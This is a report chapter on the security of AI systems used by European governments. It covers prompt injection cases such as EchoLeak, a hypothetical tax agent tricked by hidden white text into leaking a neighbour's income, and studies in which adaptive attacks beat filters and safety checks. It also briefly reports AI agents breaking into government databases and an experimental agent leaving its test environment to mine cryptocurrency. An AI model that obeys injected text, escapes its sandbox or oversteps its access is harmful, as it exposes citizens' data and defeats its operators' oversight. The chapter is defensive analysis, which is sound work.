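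But a victim might not notice such a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes Shadowleak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research function when it was connected to a Gmail account. The researchers reported success in all their repeated tests. Because the data left from the provider's servers, the theft might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own devices.

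### An agent in the tax office

In a comment on EchoLeak, the software developer Willison (2025) points out that this kind of theft requires three things, all of which Copilot had: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

A hypothetical agent reads citizens' letters, queries the tax register and can send mail. The office has given the agent's account access to all five million records because that was the easiest setup. A citizen sends a letter about a payment deadline and adds, in white type below the signature, that the case also concerns a neighbour and that the reply should state the neighbour's income. If the agent complies, the office itself sends one citizen's tax data to another.

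NCSC calls this weakness excessive agency, meaning that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. Answering the letter requires only one record and a reply to the sender, but the agent can open five million records and write to anyone. It also sends the reply without asking a member of staff. A model that resists injection better would make the theft less likely but leave all these permissions in place.

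The office can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three things the theft depends on, but removing any of them also takes away some of the service.

| What the office removes | How | What it loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent accepts only web forms with fixed choices, dates and tax numbers | Automatic handling of letters and attachments, which staff must read again | Notes or company names in the register may contain text that outsiders wrote |
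| Access to secrets | The agent uses only public guidance | Answers about a citizen's own balance or deadline | The agent may give wrong advice |
| A way out | The agent drafts replies but cannot send them, browse the web or load links and images | Immediate replies, because someone has to send each one | The person sending the reply may overlook the neighbour's income |

A less drastic measure is to restrict the agent's access to the register. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The tax agent could then open only the sender's record, and an attacker could steal only their own data. Citizens would still get personal answers, but staff would have to handle joint assessments and inheritances, which involve several people's records. The office would also have to verify who the sender is,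 for example through an electronic identity, because anyone can type another person's name at the bottom of a letter.

Restricting where the agent can send mail is less effective than it looks. Even if the agent can write only to the sender's registered address, the attacker still receives details of the neighbour's income, because the attacker is the sender. However, the office then knows whom to investigate.

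None of this protects the records themselves. If the agent can also grant payment deferrals or change bank details, an injected instruction could cause harm without any data leaving the office. In a fictional scenario in NCSC's risk assessment, a criminal takes control of agents across a tax filing system and uses them to trigger fraudulent refunds, switch off fraud warnings and send out taxpayers' data. The criminal gets in through a flaw in the agent platform rather than through a letter, but the size of the loss still depends on what the agents are allowed to do.

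### Teaching models to resist

Developers have tried to stop injection by changing the prompt, training the model and filtering its inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, including some designed to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model. Earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and kept trying. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero.

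Two of the defences change only the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of standard attacks got past them, but more than 95% of adaptive ones did. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 2% for standard attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

Filters are separate models that check text for injected instructions. Attackers got past three of four tested filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of these texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block genuine letters. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against simple attacks.

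The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power, and in the automated attacks on filters they could see how high the filter scored each attempt for suspicion. Someone who writes to a tax office gets no such feedback. But if the office uses a commercial product, an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email contains an instruction for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%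 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

The contestants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injection, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. But a later experiment suggests that the bound may be too low for attackers with better tools. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. In a replica of the contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%.

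OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and has used its attacks to train newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities. The average may hide weak spots. One type of direct attack fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and OpenAI gives its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol only as "below 10%".

The figures for indirect injection are less impressive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the success rate of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.77%, about 75 times the rate for direct ones. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI published a safety report on two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, in October 2026. 鲍's Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives their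 scores for resisting indirect attacks, which correspond to failure rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. VentureBeat reports how Claude Opus 4.6 performed when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model | Test of indirect injection | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public contest | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
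| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Scenarios with hidden instructions | 4.8% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Astra | Scenarios with hidden instructions | 8.5% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 2.87% | 鲍 |
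| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's tests | 4.20% | 鲍 |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Astra has the higher failure rate in the table. The setting can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor based on long office tasks, contains successful attacks on models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

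A low rate per attempt can also mislead, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-6 Sol's attack success rate of 2.87% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once with 24 letters, and a 95% chance with 100. This calculation probably overstates the risk because it assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a rate of 17.8% per attempt, it predicts a 99% chance of success within 24 attempts, but the measured figure was only 78.6% within 200. Some combinations of task and attack apparently fail however often they are repeated. Even so, an office that receives thousands of letters a day should not regard a 3% failure rate as protection.

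### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Another approach is to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the consequences with ordinary software. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on such designs. One such design separates a trusted plan from untrusted data.

In the tax office, the software would fix the plan before any model read the letter: identify the sender, work out what they are asking, open their record, draft a reply. A model with no tools would then read the letter and fill in a few fields, such as the type of question and the tax year. Ordinary code would carry out the plan. The white text below the signature could put a wrong value in a field, but it could not add the step "open the neighbour's record", however the attacker worded it.

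The disadvantage of this design is that it follows a fixed plan, so a member of staff has to deal with any letter that raises an unexpected issue. The design also does not check whether statements are true, so the model can copy a false date from a letter into a field.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. It reduces the number of records that a successful attack can reach, from five million to one for the tax agent. It does not make injection less likely, so a success rate is the wrong measure of it. The office has to maintain more detailed permissions and revise them whenever the agent gets a new task.

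Human approval protects against mistakes as well as attacks, but it takes time. If the tax agent drafts 500 replies a day and a caseworker spends two minutes checking each, the checks take almost 17 hours a day, or more than two full-time jobs. They may still be worthwhile, since the Borken pilot saved time overall even with human checks.

Approval also works only if reviewers see what the agent did. The successful attacks in the contest usually left no trace in the final answer, so a caseworker who read only the agent's summary would have approved them. Agents keep logs of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

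Ordinary software should show the reviewer the few facts that matter. Blockchain News describes such a control in OpenAI's products, where users see exactly what information would be sent out and must confirm before it is. The tax office could display the outgoing letter beside a list of every record the agent opened, so that two records opened for a question about one person would stand out.

Some developers are replacing requests for the user's permission with automatic safety checks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes one example, Auto Mode in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. If the runs had been independent, zero successes in 720 would rule out a success rate much above 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger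 then designed an attack for this system and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He arranged the agent's surroundings so that its normal way of working led to the harm, without ever telling the model to do anything harmful.

### The joint guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It advises offices to start with few permissions, extend them gradually and require human approval for high-impact actions. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive process could simply be reduced or abolished.

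A fictional purchasing agent illustrates the danger. An organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews its permissions only when the agent starts work. An attacker gains the agent's permissions by compromising a minor tool it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted account carried out every action.

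The advice on permissions has the best support. The agencies want systems to check an agent's authority at every request, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. These controls do not depend on the model recognising an attack, so the results of Nasr and colleagues do not undermine them. The agencies also recommend requiring approval before data leave the network. EchoLeak shows that an office has to interpret this advice broadly, because the data left when a program loaded an image, which few people would think of as sending a message.

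The evidence for filters is weaker, and the agencies describe input controls as a partial remedy. They also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against the office's policy. If that agent is a language model and reads the same letter, the same text may manipulate it too. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several detectors. An office should therefore be cautious about counting such checks as independent layers of protection.

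The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the hardest part of the advice to apply. Taken literally, it would exclude both the tax agent and the Borken pilot, and it would leave agents with little to do, because much of a public authority's work involves personal data. It could also permit dangerous tasks. Many offices would consider summarising an employee's email low-risk, but EchoLeak exploited an assistant that did this.

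Offices would do better to list what an agent can read, whose text reaches it, and where it can send or change something. An agent that sorts confidential applications but cannot send anything out may be safer than one that answers harmless questions but has access to every mailbox. The tax office could reasonably use its agent to draft replies if the software opened only a verified sender's record and a caseworker sent each letter. Some injected text would still get through and distort a draft. David C advises that the task may not suit a language model if an office cannot tolerate that remaining risk.

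## How often are government AI systems attacked in practice?

Nobody has published a reliable count of attacks on government AI systems. The public record for 2025 and 2026 includes thousands of attacks on public authorities' websites, networks and suppliers, but there appears to be no confirmed case of an attacker manipulating the AI part of a European government's system. Either such attacks are still rare, or authorities are failing to notice them.

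### What the statistics count

The main European figures come from *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), which counted 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. ENISA could not assign 28.5% of them to a sector. Of the rest, 38.2% hit public administration, about five times the share that hit transport, the second most affected sector.

The next edition, ENISA (2026), covers calendar year 2025 and puts public administration at 31.8% of incidents, still far ahead of every other sector. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the total as 8,257, which means about 2,600 incidents against public bodies. Of these, 81.8% were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. That leaves fewer than 500 incidents of other kinds, such as data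 breaches and ransomware.

*ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (Bakatsis, 2025) recorded 586 incidents in public administration in 2024. Almost 64% were DDoS attacks, which were usually short and rarely did much damage. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) was responsible for 46% of them. By contrast, 58% of the incidents against local authorities involved intrusions. Germany also tested AI agents on real data in municipalities.

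ENISA collects these incidents mainly from public sources, and for the general editions it adds anonymised information from member states and partner organisations. The totals therefore depend heavily on what becomes public. Bakatsis found 586 incidents in 2024, while Boutemeur and colleagues' figures imply at least 1,300 against public administration in the twelve months from July 2024. Some of the difference may be a real increase, but differences in how incidents were collected could explain much of it. Bakatsis writes that national authorities' numbers are almost certainly different.

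None of these figures measures attacks on AI. ENISA sorts incidents by sector and by what the attacker did, such as flooding a site with traffic or breaking into a network. If attackers flood a citizens' portal and take down its chatbot, ENISA classifies the incident the same way as one at a portal without a chatbot.

Incident counts may leave out attacks that need no break-in. Bakatsis defines an incident as unauthorised access to an information system. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV only sends a document, which the office's AI assistant is authorised to open. Someone who learns to trick a fraud-scoring system would, if caught, probably be recorded as a fraudster rather than as an attacker of the system.

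### When AI is the attacker

In several prominent cases from 2026 involving AI and governments, AI was the attacker rather than the target. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database, according to CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026). Knox (2026) reports in *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act* that the intrusion happened in June and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in September.

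*AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents that apparently tried to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada while looking for public data. In November, Canada detected a breach of its export controls portal during a wave of activity that officials attributed to attackers with AI-enabled tools, according to *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data*, an entry by Bureau of AI in an online incident tracker.

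The targets in these accounts were databases, websites and portals rather than AI models, so the cases should not count as attacks on government AI. They are still a reason to patch ordinary software faster.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concentrates on attackers' use of AI. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, features two incidents: a laboratory in which AI agents tested malware against security products, and a campaign in which an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. GAO warns that generative AI brings new risks that can expand the attack surface, including when defenders build it into their own security tools. This supports the claim that AI systems can be attacked, but none of the report's four research questions concerns how often that happens, and the report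 gives no rate.

### Attacks, flaws and accidents

Reports on AI security often list real attacks alongside laboratory demonstrations and ordinary malfunctions. The table separates the three, using cases collected by Ireland's NCSC and by Boutemeur and colleagues.

| Case | What happened | Kind | Affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users flooded a Microsoft chatbot with abuse, and within 24 hours it was writing offensive posts itself | Attack | A company | NCSC |
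| Ray, 2024 | Attackers ran their own code on AI computing clusters and stole data | Attack | Companies | NCSC |
| Poisoned models and packages, 2024–25 | Attackers used public repositories to spread malicious code | Attack | Software developers | Boutemeur and colleagues |
| Lazarus packages, 2025 | Fake recruiters got developers to install malicious code | Attack | Software developers | NCSC |
| Langflow | A flaw left thousands of installations open to compromise | Flaw | Several industries | NCSC |
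| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers showed that an email could make Copilot leak data | Flaw | No known victim | NCSC |
| Rules File Backdoor, 2025 | Hidden instructions in a configuration file could steer AI coding assistants | Flaw | No victim named | Boutemeur and colleagues |
| Zillow, 2021 | A pricing model overvalued homes, at a cost of around $300 million | Accident | A company | NCSC |
| Cryptocurrency mining, 2025 | An experimental agent left its test environment and began mining | Accident | Its developers | NCSC |

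The table includes no attacks on government AI systems. The only case in which outsiders corrupted a working model by influencing what it learned is Tay, from ten years ago. A government chatbot that does not learn from its users could not fail in the same way.

The attacks on Ray are more relevant to authorities that run their own models. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI computation over many machines. NCSC reports that the attackers used several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed. Control of the machines let the attackers take whatever was stored there, so they did not need to manipulate a model. This was conventional hacking of AI infrastructure, which a CSIRT already knows how to investigate.

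Langflow is a Python package for building AI applications by connecting models to data sources and tools. A critical flaw in it allowed remote code execution, so an outsider could run commands on the server. Such a server often stores the keys to everything it connects, so an intruder might also reach the document store and the tools.

The date of the Langflow flaw is uncertain. NCSC gives January 2025, but its reference leads to a vulnerability with a 2026 number. Boutemeur and colleagues had already mentioned a critical Langflow flaw in October 2025, so there have probably been at least two. NCSC describes thousands of installations as exposed but does not say how many were broken into, so they can't be counted as attacks.

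### How a supplier's problem reaches an authority

An authority may depend on Ray or Langflow through a supplier without having heard of either. The three main routes for an attacker are a software library, a model file and a supplier's account.

Programmers build most software from libraries, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public repositories such as PyPI (for the language Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Each library can require others, which the installer fetches automatically. A malicious library can run as soon as a developer installs it and copy the passwords and keys on that computer. If it also gets into the server that assembles the finished product, every customer, including the authority, receives it in the next update, which looks like a routine one from a trusted company.

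Members of the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea, posed as recruiters and set developers coding tasks that required malicious packages. A newer trick, called slopsquatting, exploits AI coding assistants, which sometimes recommend libraries that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation.

A model file can carry malicious code, and researchers found 91 models on Hugging Face that did. The code runs with the permissions of whatever program loads the file. On a server that hosts a document assistant, those permissions may include reading every document the assistant can search.

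The simplest way into a government system is through a supplier's account. Suppliers often have standing access to a customer's systems for maintenance, so an attacker who steals a technician's password can log in as the supplier. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, counted 32 of the institutions' service providers affected by malicious activity in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. One had access to an institution's internal systems, and its compromise led to a significant incident there.

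One compromised supplier can affect many authorities at once. Pogorelec describes a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT company that disrupted personnel systems at around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. AI suppliers may pose a similar risk because a few companies provide the models for many public bodies.

An authority can ask each supplier for a list of the components in its product. When a flaw in a component such as Langflow becomes public, the authority can use the list to check at once whether it is affected, but the list does not stop an attack. Suppliers can also approve each new version of a library before using it, though this delays urgent security fixes as well as malicious updates.

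### What staff use without approval

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. A caseworker might paste a medical report into a private chatbot account to get a summary. The authority then has no contract with the provider and no record of what the caseworker shared, and the authority will probably never find out if someone breaks into the account.

Attackers can also exploit shadow AI without knowing how to manipulate models. Boutemeur and colleagues report that in late 2024 attackers compromised Chrome browser extensions, particularly those for AI and VPNs. Others set up fake websites for popular AI tools, including DeepSeek, to spread malware. Employees looking for tools that their office does not provide are likely victims.

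Ireland's NCSC surveyed 77 people about attacks on government AI systems and received twelve replies, from eight government departments and four agencies. Eleven of the twelve respondents were concerned about shadow AI, including seven who were very concerned. Six were very concerned about supply chain risks from AI vendors, but only two were very concerned about model poisoning.

Twelve answers are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if NCSC had drawn the twelve at random from a large group, eleven out of twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 62% to almost 100%. They were not a random sample, and people who worry about AI security are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The share among all 77 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 65 who did not reply were concerned, to 99%, if all of them were.

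The eleven officials also reported concern, not incidents, so their answers do not show that any leak occurred. The survey does suggest that shadow AI is worth investigating. It might occur because half of the responding organisations allow only some staff to use cloud-based language models. NCSC notes that this restriction is sometimes proportionate caution, but that in other cases it makes unapproved use more likely.

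### Two readings of a thin record

Attackers may not bother with government AI because easier methods still work. NoName057(16) can take a ministry's website offline without any knowledge of language models. Ransomware groups earn money by encrypting municipalities' files, and Pogorelec reports that ransomware claims made up 36% of the financially motivated incidents against public administration. Buying a stolen password is also easier than spending weeks finding a prompt injection that works.

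ENISA's evidence fits this reading. Boutemeur and colleagues conclude from public evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems directly. Most government AI is also new and has limited permissions. An assistant that searches handbooks contains little that a criminal could sell, and Borken's agent was a pilot overseen by a caseworker.

However, there may be little public evidence of attacks on government AI because nobody is looking for them. Few of the Irish organisations had any monitoring designed for AI. Across the EU, only about a third of the public institutions that ENISA surveyed carry out full, regular security assessments, according to the Polish article *Urzędy są najczęściej atakowanym sektorem w UE* (2026). It also reports that public bodies often take more than three months to fix known vulnerabilities. These delays support both explanations,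 since they also keep easier routes open to attackers.

Even when authorities detect a break-in, the public often doesn't learn how the attackers first got in. Bakatsis found that this information was largely missing from open sources. An attack that began with a poisoned document could therefore appear in the statistics as an unexplained data breach. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

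Reporting duties can bring cases to light, but only those that organisations notice. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. The agent was again the attacker, but the case shows how a notification to a data protection authority can document a new kind of attack.

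Boutemeur and colleagues point out that ransomware and DDoS attacks become visible quickly, often because the attackers boast about them, while reports on espionage appear between six months and more than four years later. If a foreign intelligence service were reading a ministry's documents through its AI assistant today, the public might not hear of it until 2030 or later.

A lack of evidence can't confirm the second reading. But if attackers were regularly stealing data through government assistants, some of it would probably surface. Of the intrusions that Boutemeur and colleagues recorded, 68.6% ended with the stolen data on criminal forums, usually for sale. The absence of any known case is therefore modest evidence that criminals are not yet stealing much data this way.

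The same argument does not work for quiet manipulation. If someone skewed a fraud score or planted a false rule in a document store, there would be no stolen data to sell and no ransom note, and the resulting decisions would look like ordinary errors. Attackers' preference for easier routes is probably the better explanation for the lack of known thefts and outages, but the record on manipulation and espionage is too weak to support either explanation.

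### What data would tell them apart

How much an empty record proves depends on how likely authorities are to notice an attack. Suppose that attackers manipulate ten government AI systems in a year, and that each authority notices with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices any of the ten attacks is:

(1 − d)¹⁰

If each attack has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that ten attacks all go undetected is 60%, so an empty record would be unsurprising. If each has a 50% chance of being detected, that figure falls to 0.1%, and an empty record would be strong evidence against ten attacks. Nobody knows the detection rate for European governments, but testers could measure it by sending harmless hidden instructions to a random sample of offices, with their managers' permission, and recording how many offices noticed.

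A CSIRT could also search the stored logs of a random sample of AI systems for past attacks. If it examined 300 systems with good logs and found nothing, it could be 95% confident that attackers had manipulated fewer than 1% of such systems, provided the search would have detected an attack. Finding even a few unreported cases would show that authorities had been missing them. But many offices may not have kept suitable logs, and those that did are probably better protected than the rest.

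Governments lack a complete inventory of their AI systems, so a count of attacks can't be turned into a rate. Five attacks would be much more alarming among 50 systems than among 50,000.

Investigators could test what attackers prefer most directly by studying ordinary break-ins. When intruders enter a network that contains an AI assistant, investigators could record whether they tried to use it. If intruders usually ignored the assistant and went for passwords and file servers, that would support the view that attackers can still get what they want in easier ways. If they often questioned the assistant or changed its documents without the office noticing, the lack of recorded attacks would be very weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

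## What does the AI Act require for the security of a government AI system?

The AI Act's security requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which the act defines mainly by a list of uses, not by how much damage an attacker could do with them. An authority must therefore classify a system to know which duties apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the act and postponed most of these duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the act's text with these changes included.

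### Classifying three systems

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the act, and this second condition matters more for public offices. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that point 5(a) of the annex covers systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits.

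A model that scores whether applicants qualify for housing support is therefore high-risk, and probably remains so even if a caseworker makes every decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a recruitment tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override its rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The same reasoning would apply to the housing support score.

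Article 6(3) exempts a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. In the European Commission's recruitment examples, sorting degrees into standard categories can count as preparatory work, but producing suitability scores cannot. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict, for example, someone's behaviour or economic situation.

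The agent that the German district of Borken tested on applications for care costs is a borderline case for the exemption. Sorting papers looks like preparation, but extracting figures for the asset check is closer to the decision, because a missed bank account could change the outcome. The provider could argue for the exemption if the agent only copied figures into fields, but not if it judged whether someone had too much money to qualify.

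The French family benefits score is harder to classify. It predicts overpayments, which is profiling, but it is used to select households for checks, not to decide what benefits they are entitled to. Annex III also covers systems used to reduce or reclaim benefits, so a regulator could reasonably include a score that leads to recovering money.

Someone could also argue that a logistic regression with at most 17 variables is not an AI system. The act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow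 the guidelines.

A general document assistant is usually not high-risk. KI-SUN, which explains personnel software to Austrian federal staff, resembles the European Commission's example of an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policies. The assistant in that example is outside the recruitment category, but it could be high-risk if it affected the terms of people's employment.

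Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. Applied strictly, this would make many commercial office assistants high-risk. Providers therefore have a strong reason to write clear exclusions, which shift responsibility to any customer who ignores them.

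The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. For example, it does not cover an intelligence service's tool for searching intercepted messages. If the police used the same tool to investigate burglaries, the act would apply to that use.

| System | Classification | Main security duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Score for housing support | High-risk | Article 15 and its supporting duties for the provider, Article 26 for the deployer |
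| Assistant that searches handbooks | Usually not high-risk | No specific ones, only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| Intelligence service's search tool | Outside the act | None |

A powerful assistant can therefore fall outside Article 15. An attacker could do more harm with the hypothetical tax agent, which can open five million records, than with the housing score, but answering tax letters is not a use listed in Annex III. The authority still has duties under NIS2 and data protection law. It can also require the Article 15 measures in its contract with the supplier, which would be sensible for agents with wide permissions, whatever their classification.

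### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. Its fifth paragraph deals with attacks.

The paragraph first requires systems to be "resilient", which is a weaker standard than immunity. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so knowing that a model follows 3% of injected instructions is not enough to tell whether it complies with the law.

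The Act refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". This phrase fits an applicant who hides instructions in a letter, because the office has authorised the applicant to send text but not to change how the system works. It is a poorer fit for a corrupt inspector who falsifies the audits that a model learns from, because the office employs the inspector to record audit results. The Act's later wording on data poisoning does not mention third parties, so a careful provider would guard against insiders as well.

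Attackers must not be able to alter the system's "use, outputs or performance". An attacker who lowers a fraud score alters an output, one who gets an agent to send out a neighbour's tax data alters its use, and one who slows the service with a flood of requests alters its performance. The phrase "by exploiting system vulnerabilities" covers the whole system and not only the model, so it includes vulnerabilities such as an unpatched server.

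The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so an agent that reads letters needs a defence against prompt injection that the French score does not. A provider can also justify weaker measures for a system that could do little harm.

The last sentence requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

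This list does not name prompt injection, although a letter containing injected instructions can count as an input designed to cause a mistake. It also does not clearly cover a false passage planted in a document store, because the act describes data poisoning as manipulating the training data set, and an assistant never trains on the passage. The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC covers both. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection as attacks, and its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while it is running. A standard cannot change the law, but the opening requirement of resilience probably already covers planted documents, since they alter the system's outputs.

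### What else the provider must do

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimate how serious they are, update this assessment with what it learns once customers are using the system, and adopt measures to address them. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

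Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If criminals used an AI system to trigger fraudulent refunds, the loss to the treasury might not count as one of these risks, although Article 15 would still cover the attack. A public body should therefore add financial loss and disruption to its own risk assessment.

Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand. A threshold means little unless it specifies the attacker, because a model that passes a test with standard attacks can still fail against nearly all attacks adapted to it.

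Other articles affect security too. Article 10 requires the provider to document where training data came from and to keep it as free of errors as possible, which makes poisoning easier to find. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to override its output or stop it.

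After the sale, the provider must collect and review customers' experience with the system under a written monitoring plan. If the provider has reason to think the system does not comply with the act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The European Union's amending regulation dropped the intended binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before most of the high-risk duties begin.

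Nobody outside the provider has to check a benefits-scoring system before it goes into use. For every Annex III category except biometrics, Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. This is cheaper and quicker than an outside assessment, but a provider that misunderstands prompt injection will probably overlook it in the assessment. Mistakes may then be found only through a customer's tests, an incident or an inspection by a market surveillance authority.

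### What the deployer must do

A public body that uses somebody else's high-risk system has the duties in Article 26. It must:

- take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, warn the provider and the market surveillance authority of risks, and suspend use if following the instructions could create such a risk
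- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

It must also report serious incidents, and it has to use the provider's information for any data protection impact assessment.

A public body's security duties under Article 26 depend largely on the system's instructions, because the article contains no general duty to secure the system. If the instructions allow only two people to edit the document store, an office that lets everyone upload files breaks Article 26. A breach is harder to identify when the instructions do not mention the document store. A public body should therefore ask for the instructions before it signs the contract and check whether they cover permissions, updates and untrusted documents.

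An authority that rents a hosted system may also control only the log of who signed in, while the provider holds the log of what the model read and did. Both must keep their logs for at least six months, but the contract should settle who keeps which logs and how quickly the authority can obtain those held by the provider. Six months may be too short, because espionage can take years to discover, and an office that deletes its logs at the legal minimum could by then have none left from the time of the attack. Keeping logs longer costs money and means storing more personal data.

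### When an authority becomes a provider

An authority that builds or commissions a system and runs it under its own name is a provider from the start, even if it never sells the system. If the French family benefits funds' risk score counts as high-risk, the funds would be both its provider and its deployer, and would have to meet Article 15, write the technical documentation and assess their own compliance.

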